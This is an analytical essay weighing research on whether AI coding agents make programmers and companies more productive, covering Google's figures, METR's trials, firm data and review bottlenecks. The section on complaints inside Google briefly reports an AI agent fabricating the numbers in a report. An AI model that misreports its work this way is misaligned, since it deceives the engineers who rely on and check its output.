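| Study | What Google migrated | AI's share of the changes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziftci and colleagues | Identification numbers, 39 migrations | 74% | About 50%, estimated |
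| Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues | Identification numbers in Google's advertising software | 80% | About 50%, estimated |
| Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues | Two AI models | Not given | 84% and 88% |

The second study, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025), shares several authors with the first and seems to cover much of the same work, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In both, AI wrote most of the changes, but the saving was more modest because engineers still had to find the right places in the code, review the results and release them carefully. In most cases they also had to undo some of the model's changes.

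The figures for the two AI models cover less of the job. They leave out the time spent building the agents and writing the playbooks, which may be small per model if Google spreads it over thousands. They also leave out what happens after release. Many of the migrated models were not yet in use, and Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for subtle errors that might appear later.

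The two models in the time comparison may also have been unusually easy for the agents. People had already migrated both of them, and the playbooks were also drawn from two models that people had already migrated. The paper doesn't specify whether these were the same pair. If they were, the agents had guidance based on the finished migrations of the same models. On six other models, the full system completed between 59% and 95% of checklist items, as scored by an AI judge, and it did worst on the two largest models. For small open-source models, experts estimated that the work went only 1.7 times faster.

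However, the people who migrated the two models by hand wrote no automated tests, while the agents did, so the agents delivered more in the shorter time.

Pichai compared Google's speed with what it could have done a year earlier, when it already had AI tools for migrations, whereas the paper's comparison was with work done entirely by hand. He didn't say whether "faster" meant fewer hours of engineers' work or an earlier finishing date. A sixfold gain on one migration is believable, but it doesn't apply even to all migrations. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) reports that when Google moved software from one family of processor chips to another, automated tools produced only about 1% of the changes that rewrote code tied to the old chips.

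### Complaints from inside Google

Four weeks after Pichai announced the 75% figure, Google employees were mocking the company's AI tools on an internal message board, 404 Media reported. One post, which got more than 400 upvotes, showed a message from Google's internal coding tool, Jetski, that another agent had made up the numbers in a report. Another, with more than 160 upvotes, showed the author of huge AI-written code changes as a dancing Barbie and the reviewers as a grim J. Robert Oppenheimer.

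Jokes like these suggest that many colleagues recognise the problem, but they don't show how often it occurs. Google has well over 100,000 employees, and those who enjoy complaining about AI are more likely to vote for such a post. Some of the people who laughed may be happy using Jetski most of the time.

Two anonymous employees gave 404 Media more specific accounts. One said that tests, builds and human review, rather than writing code, now held up the work. He also described pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI. Such pressure is a reason to be wary of comparisons like Pichai's, although it doesn't show that anyone inflated the migration figure. The other said that managers had cancelled a testing project and moved him to one about agents, and that he was sending out his CV. A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to criticise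 its internal tools and uses their feedback to improve them.

Google bars most employees from using Claude Code or Codex because of security concerns, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). But three former employees said that some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used Claude Code, including people working on Google's own Gemini models. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) added that several engineers had reportedly threatened to leave when someone proposed taking it away. That detail is second-hand, and the threats may not have been serious.

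If the former employees are right, some of the people best placed to judge Google's models preferred a competitor's tool in the spring of 2026. That fits Pichai's later admission that Google had to improve at coding. Other employees may still have found Google's own tools useful, and a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that employees had adopted them on a tremendous scale.

High use is weak evidence that engineers like a tool when they have reasons to be seen using it. The Decoder reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks, and that the company ranked teams by their use of Jetski. A former employee told Bloomberg that AI use also counted in performance reviews. The same person said engineers often ran into limits on computing power when they tried to use the tools, so some may have used them less than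 they wanted to.

### Whether reviewing is a lesser job

Nolan Lawson, a web developer, thinks programmers are losing the more satisfying part of their work. In *We mourn our craft* (2026), he compared the new role to that of an airport security officer, checking that AI hasn't put anything dangerous into the product. Andrej Karpathy, by contrast, found programming with agents more fun because much of the drudgery was gone. He predicted a split between engineers who mainly liked writing code and those who mainly liked building things.

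Accounts also differ on how much skill the new work takes. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues write that reviewing and fixing a migrated AI model arguably requires less expertise than migrating it from scratch, while Simon Willison needs all of his 25 years of experience to use agents well. Both could be right, because the tasks are different. The reviewer of a migration can compare the new program with one that already works, but someone who asks an agent for a new payment system has to notice what is missing without a working version to compare it with.

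Lopopolo sees the job as mainly different. His engineers still need discipline, but they apply it more to the agents' instructions, checks and tools than to the code. Supervising agents can also be tiring. One man told Axios (*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026) that ordinary hard work was like running a marathon, while managing agents was like watching a gripping television series: "One tires you out and the other keeps you up all night."

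These accounts mostly come from people who direct agents themselves. They choose the task, know what they asked for and can stop when they have had enough. The reviewer in the Oppenheimer joke has to approve a large change that a colleague's agent wrote and that the colleague may not understand either. That reviewer has more to read, less control over how much arrives and none of the pleasure of having built something.

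## Experiments on whether AI makes programmers faster

Engineers cannot easily tell how much time agents save, whether they enjoy directing them or complain about them. They would need to know how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they rarely do the same task both ways.

Comparing engineers who use AI with engineers who don't can mislead, because keen users may write more code anyway or work on newer software that suits the tools. In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or for which tasks, so other differences tend to even out. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the same developers. At Microsoft, a comparison based on who had chosen to adopt an AI tool suggested a gain of 8%, while the randomised comparison suggested 27%. At Accenture, a consulting firm, the figures were 53% and 18%.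 These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the first method can err in either direction, so no fixed adjustment would correct it.

### Code completion at four companies, 2022 to 2024

In an early experiment, researchers at GitHub asked 95 developers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished about 55% faster. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), this productivity figure appears more often than any other in the literature it covers, though it comes from one short exercise. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) points out that the participants were freelancers from the hiring site Upwork and that about half earned less than $10,000 a year.

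Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot, then a code completion tool, to randomly chosen developers before the rest, and the researchers counted pull requests. The table shows the change in pull requests for developers who took up the tool. The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

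| Company | Trial period | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 in the analysis | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined figure gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft's trial accounts for nearly two thirds of it. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, because developers who had not been offered Copilot were asking for it. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial's patchy data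 would lower the combined gain to 21%.

The number of pull requests is an imperfect measure too, because a developer can split the same work into more of them. Still, this is good evidence that code completion helped many developers in 2022 and 2023, and that it helped less experienced ones most.

In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues timed 96 Google engineers on one task, which was to add a service that records messages from a made-up product. The engineers started from ten files of code they had not seen before. Half could use AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a description. They took 96 minutes on average, and the other half took 114. After adjusting for seniority and daily hours of coding, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, but the interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more. Individual times ranged from four minutes to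 four and a half hours, so a sample of 96 was too small for a precise estimate.

The researchers acknowledged that they were testing their own employer's tools. Their result fits the modest estimate Pichai gave a year later. If engineers spent about 43% of their time on work like that in the experiment and saved 21% of that time, Google's engineering would speed up by 10%.

### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

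METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took two hours on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

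*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR, which ran the experiment, also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected a cut of about 38%.

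The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the AI often lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. The fifth cause was overoptimism about AI, which may have led developers to use it where it didn't help.

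When they could use AI, the developers also produced 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, so measuring productivity by lines alone would have shown a large increase.

METR's estimate that AI increased task time by 19% had an interval from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a method better suited to small groups and gets an interval that just includes zero. It also shows that AI raised total hours by 24%. Both figures are correct, but the 19% is an average proportional increase across tasks, while long tasks count for more in the total. For example, if AI leaves a ten-minute job unchanged and turns a 100-minute job into 140 minutes, the average proportional increase is about 18%, but total time rises by 36%.

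I would be a mistake to read the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down in general, and METR warned against doing so.

The experiment shows that programmers can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, which is a problem for every survey that asks them how much time they save. But it covered only 16 people in one unusual setting, so we can't use it to work out how much to subtract from anyone else's estimate.

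### METR's second trial and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
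| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a gain in speed, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

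A few such tasks can change the result completely. Suppose an engineer at the online shop has ten tasks. AI cuts two of them from 20 hours each to two, but the other eight take two hours each with or without it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20. If the engineer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves no time.

The first trial had a milder form of this problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

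The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off regardless of AI. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who used agents often worked on something else while the agent was running, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The second claim seems right to me because the tools had improved, but the developers' reluctance supports it less than it appears to.

 

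The developers in the first trial also believed that AI saved them time, and it didn't. But a difference between two and 20 hours is hard to attribute to misjudgement. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, puts the overall gain at about 6%, and at about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. That experiment also began before the agents improved at the end of 2025, so some of its data describe older tools.

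METR has since turned to surveys as well. METR (2026) calls them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

### Trials with coding agents in 2026

The newest trials are small and compare agents with other ways of working. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The study measured this gain against a deliberately limited chatbot, on a small new program, with GPT-4.1, a model from spring 2025.

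*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a company trial in which two professional robotics engineers attempted each of six tasks with an AI agent and two without. On the first day, those with the agent took at least as long on every task as those without it. On one 30-minute task, both agent users ran out of time, while the other two developers finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The team lead also rated the agent users' solutions worse on four of the six tasks. With so few people, one developer's bad day could account for much of the difference.

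A far larger trial took place in August 2026. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to one of three groups: no AI, Copilot with a weaker Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of models that included stronger ones. The researchers expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests scored their code.

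The trial avoids METR's main difficulty because the company switched off everyone's AI tools beforehand and participants couldn't choose which tasks were included. It also tests work similar to the shop's discount request. Each participant received half the tasks as precise specifications. For the other half, they had to work out the requirements from transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague. But the researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt. AI saves the most work on those tasks, so the trial may understate AI's benefit in a normal week. The trial's registry entry gives no results.

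The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how the agents of late 2026 affect programmers' speed. Agents probably speed up many programming tasks, especially small, self-contained ones, but the published trials don't reliably measure the effect on experienced professionals working on large code bases.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Companies need engineers to understand the code they approve, as well as to work fast. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this understanding in a trial connected with Anthropic, which has no commercial interest in finding that AI hinders learning. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

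The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, but four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

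Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
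| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups were tiny and participants were not randomly assigned to a way of working, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. The people who asked good questions may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

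Balepur and colleagues found a similar loss with an agent. After building the game, students answered questions about their own code, and those who had used the agent did much worse. All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better, and they did so because they started with more complete code. Among students who started with equally good code, the agent users did worse.

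Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically (78% against 62% on the questions), but they still scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot and written code themselves. This is the most worrying result for people whose main job is to review, because it suggests that people understand code less well when they review it than when they write it.

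Neither trial asked anyone to review a colleague's code, and both tested people within a couple of hours. An engineer with 20 years' experience won't forget how to spot `>` where the discount rule needs `>=`. The danger is greater for junior engineers and for anyone whose team adopts a new library that only the agents have used. Brockman told OpenAI's teams that whoever submits code should understand it. These results suggest that engineers will need to set aside time to understand the agent's code, which reduces the time the agent saves.

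### From one task to a company's output

Timing single tasks can make AI look worse than it is. Suppose a software change takes an engineer eight hours by hand. With an agent it takes ten hours, but only three of those need the engineer's attention. A trial that measures the time until the change is ready would show a 25% slowdown, but the engineer could run three agents at once and finish three changes in those ten hours.

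It can also make AI look better. If the shop's engineers write 20 changes a week and AI cuts the time for each by 21%, they can write 25. But if their colleagues can review only 20, customers still get only 20. METR's timings included the author's corrections after review, but not the reviewer's time.

Trials with assigned tasks also don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. An engineer with a fast agent may take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and some of those will be worth little. Researchers also disagree on what to count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, though a typical study used five. Demirer and colleagues found that only part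 of the large gains on individual tasks carried through to released software.

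## What firms' records show about output and review

Companies' records come closer than timed tasks to showing whether AI helps a company produce more software. The records show when engineers committed code, commented on a colleague's change or marked a task as done, and several research teams have used them to track engineers for a year or more as they adopted AI tools. But people and firms chose when to start using AI, so the researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

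### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the engineers at the online shop start using an agent in July, and each goes from merging 20 pull requests a month in the spring to 30 a month by December. Over the same period, engineers at a bookseller that doesn't use AI go from 20 to 24, perhaps because both businesses are preparing for Christmas.

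| | Spring | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, with an agent from July | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Bookseller, without AI | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Difference | | | +6 |

The shop's engineers would presumably have reached 24 without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is six extra pull requests, an increase of 25%. The two businesses needn't start at the same level, because the method compares only changes.

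The estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without adopting AI, the shop would have changed as the bookseller did. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before July, but they can't rule out that something else changed at the shop that month. If the shop also got a better manager in July, the estimate of the agent's effect will include the manager's.

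Firms and engineers usually start using AI coding tools at different times, so researchers count each adopter's months from its own starting date. They call this a staggered design.

### Google's estimate for one editing tool

Tabachnyk and colleagues applied the method at Google to Transform Code, a tool that lets an engineer select code and describe a small edit in ordinary language. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with about 18,000 who had not started by December. The adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month than they otherwise would have (95% interval, 15.9% to 19.0%).

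The interval is narrow because the groups were large. It doesn't account for possible bias in the comparison, although the two groups followed similar trends before adoption.

Other results in the same paper make it hard to credit the tool with the whole 17.5%. The average user sent it only 11 requests a week, even after later improvements. The time engineers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not measurably fall. If they made more changes and each took as long as before, they must have spent more hours coding. Some of that time may have come from searches for information, which became 3.6% shorter.

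Engineers may also have started using the tool when they had a lot of code to write, for example after weeks of planning. That would explain why the effect was largest in the first two months, though Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest the tool's novelty may be the reason. The study dates from 2024, which is too early to show how coding agents have affected Google's output.

### A company that tried to double its pull requests

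*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, so this is close to a best case.

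It reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The company's records also show both the AI-written share and total output, which Google has not published together. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing. Pull requests without the label therefore fell to roughly 31% of the earlier total. AI-written pull requests replaced about two thirds of the unlabelled ones and added many more to the total.

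The AI share rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. That timing fits Brockman's account of December better than anything in Google's figures. However, the data come from one company, and the researchers don't know how it decided which pull requests to label.

#### How much of the doubling came from AI

A simple before-and-after comparison gives a 2.09-fold increase in developers' output. The main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, which comes from comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest grew as the developer used it more.

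The true effect could be larger. By early 2026 nearly everyone at the company used AI, and everyone's output was rising. Difference-in-differences leaves out any rise that the comparison group shares, even if better AI models caused it. He and colleagues therefore put the effect on the company between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

The increase could also be smaller. Two stricter versions of the method, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these versions understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but it depends on the same assumption that the growth came from AI.

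Gains also varied widely between developers. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Some of that gap may exist because developers with more to deliver have more reason to use an agent. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been zero. METR's first trial had found that AI slowed developers down on mature projects they knew well.

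Developers who used AI didn't increase their lead over those who didn't after Opus 4.5 or either of the other two model releases in the period. This is weak evidence against a leap in December, because few developers were still working without AI by then, and only 36 were after the last of the three releases.

#### Whether the engineers were gaming the target

A public target gives people a reason to split the same work into more pull requests. He and colleagues looked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers were active on one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

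The kinds of work they did also changed. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests grew 1.8-fold overall, 2.1-fold for new features and 2.6-fold for bug fixes. The increase in bug fixes could mean that engineers were clearing old bugs or that they were repairing new ones in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records from the company's issue tracker.

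Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, though $856 is still small next to an engineer's salary.

#### What happened to code review

The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold while pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

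| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If reviewers had read everything as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on as the number of changes grew, although an approval without a comment may follow a careful reading.

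AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of the same size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time looks more like waiting than rework.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which is good evidence that the company didn't suddenly start shipping broken code. It is weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts also misses outages and code that is hard to maintain.

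### More code but little more finished work at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms using about 300 million records of coding, tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to track their engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

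They had a measure of output that He and colleagues lacked. Many firms list their work in Jira, an issue tracker where a task counts as resolved once the code is in production. Jira also groups tasks into "epics", which are whole projects or features.

| Change after the firm adopted | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
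| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and epics completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase in output of more than 12%. But a firm's output could have risen by 8% or 10%, which its managers would welcome, without this study detecting it.

The 23% rise in pull requests is much smaller than the gains at the company in He and colleagues' study, but the two results may not conflict. Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter from the date it took up the tool, so their average includes engineers who hardly used it. The company in He and colleagues' study had a target to meet and no spending limit.

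Tasks might also have become bigger. If engineers with an agent combined the discount, voucher and refund rules into one task, the shop would count three tasks' worth of work as one. To check for this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI.

The comparison still depends on parallel trends. Chen and Stratton argue that firms adopted at different times largely because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than at others, and that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is reasonable, but a firm that is eager to expand may also speed up legal approval, so the timing of adoption may still be related to growth.

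#### How slower reviews can cancel the gain

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton built an economic model around this result, in which AI affects both how much code engineers produce and how good that code is when it reaches a reviewer. The effect on quality can cancel the gain in output.

Suppose the shop's reviewers have ten hours a week and spend 30 minutes on each change, so they can approve 20. With an agent, the engineers submit 26 changes instead of 20, an increase of 30%, but each change is harder to check and takes 40 minutes. The reviewers can then approve only 15, so the shop releases 25% less code than before.

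Few companies would let a review bottleneck last long. They could move engineers from writing to reviewing, or they could review less carefully. The company studied by He and colleagues mostly reviewed less carefully, using AI reviewers and approving changes without comment, and its pull requests kept getting merged. The number of merged changes therefore doesn't show whether a company has solved a review bottleneck or just relaxed its reviews.

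### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how the gain from AI shrinks between writing code and releasing it. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. Because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, they compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier.

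These are the estimates for developers who used completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could truthfully announce either a 1,630% rise in code or a 30% rise in releases for the same developers. A 30% rise in finished products per worker would be large in most industries, and it is above the upper limit that Chen and Stratton found for firms.

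Code completion alone had raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. By that comparison, agents did more than add code, perhaps because they also help with tests, commits and pull requests, which are closer to the finished product.

#### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step needs both the output of the step before and some human effort, such as review. If the human effort stays the same, the gain passed on to the next step is:

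```
gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 - θ)^(1/ρ)      where ρ = (σ - 1) / σ
```

Here *A* is how many times the output of the earlier step has grown. The Greek letter θ (theta) is how strongly the next step depends on it at the start: if θ is 0.5, 1% more code gives about 0.5% more output. The most important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. From their data, Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which is low. The table uses a θ of 0.5 as an illustration and adds a σ of 1 for comparison. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes *A* to the power θ.)

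| Growth in code | Output of the next step if σ = 0.25 | Output of the next step if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 3.16 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | Unlimited |

With the low value, doubling the code gets most of the possible gain, and writing more than that adds almost nothing because the reviewers at the shop can't approve changes they have no time to read. The gain shrinks again at every later step, so a tool that helps near the end of the process can increase output more than one that writes far more code at the beginning.

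The calculation holds human effort fixed, though the researchers acknowledge that developers would move some of their time from writing to reviewing. They derived σ from the shrinking gains, so its low value describes the pattern well but isn't independent proof that human effort causes it. Code that nobody needed would produce a similar pattern.

#### More apps without more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. Since the middle of 2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly in the Google Play Store, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience.

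People may not want the extra apps, or they may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude most of the software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses, such as the shop's discount rule, so downloads and app ratings wouldn't show whether that software had improved.

### Faster coding and the pace of AI research

AI companies also use code to develop better AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses whether AI is speeding up that research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

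"End-to-end" is an important qualifier because an experiment can take half as long to program while a lack of computing power or good ideas still delays the whole project. The finding covers AI research, not products like Gmail or Google Maps, so it doesn't show that Google's other engineers gained nothing from AI. It also appears in a safety report, where a lack of acceleration is the reassuring result.

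Second-hand figures from the same report put AI's share of Google's production code at over 75%. They put the share of pull requests produced by agents at 11.9% in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April. The two shares are hard to compare without definitions. If both are right, the most likely explanation is that the lower one covers only changes that an agent prepared and submitted itself, while the higher one also includes completions and code that an engineer got from an agent and submitted under their own name. If the agents' pull requests were of average size, they could account for at most 12 of the 75 percentage points. Most of Google's AI-written code would then still arrive in changes that a person put together, rather than from "fully autonomous digital task forces".

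OpenAI is more optimistic about acceleration but makes a similar distinction. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that coding agents seemed to be speeding up research meaningfully. The company still expected overall progress to fall short of those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

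A follow-up that OpenAI published in November tracks lines of code and experiments separately. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous reader (Grendel1209, 2026) interpreted the charts as showing about eight times as many lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Anthropic gave the same multiple for its engineers' merged code. Experiments are closer than lines of code to what a research laboratory wants, though a flat number of experiments could still mean progress if each one had become more ambitious.

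Outsiders have little chance of settling this for Anthropic. The company gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

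### Where the extra code goes

Code review is the best-supported explanation for the gap between code and output inside companies. Chen and Stratton found that reviews slowed after firms adopted agents, and He and colleagues found that the load per reviewer doubled. An anonymous Google employee described the same problem to 404 Media.

Review can't explain the whole gap, though, because pull requests on GitHub often get no review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on public GitHub projects, and still found that a gain of 17.3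 times the code came with only 1.3 times the releases. Many of those developers probably had limited time to test code and decide what to build, or had never planned a release.

Review is more common in larger AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues found that a second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people submit much of the unreviewed AI code. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without signs of AI, perhaps because reviewers were spreading the same attention over more code.

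Testing and selection also remove much of what agents produce. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe letting Google's model work unattended for 11 hours to speed up an existing Google toolkit. The codebase had nearly 17,000 automated tests. The engineers released two of the model's optimisations and rejected four in review. The rejected four took up reviewers' time and added nothing to the product.

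The two changes that survived reduced the time the toolkit needs to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made one kind of start-up 21% faster. A company that counts merged changes would count them the same as two corrected spelling mistakes. The example comes from a Google blog post promoting the model, so that night's results were probably better than usual, but it shows how poorly such counts measure value. Some of the missing output in these studies may be real improvements like these, which make existing software faster or more reliable without leading to more tasks, projects or releases.

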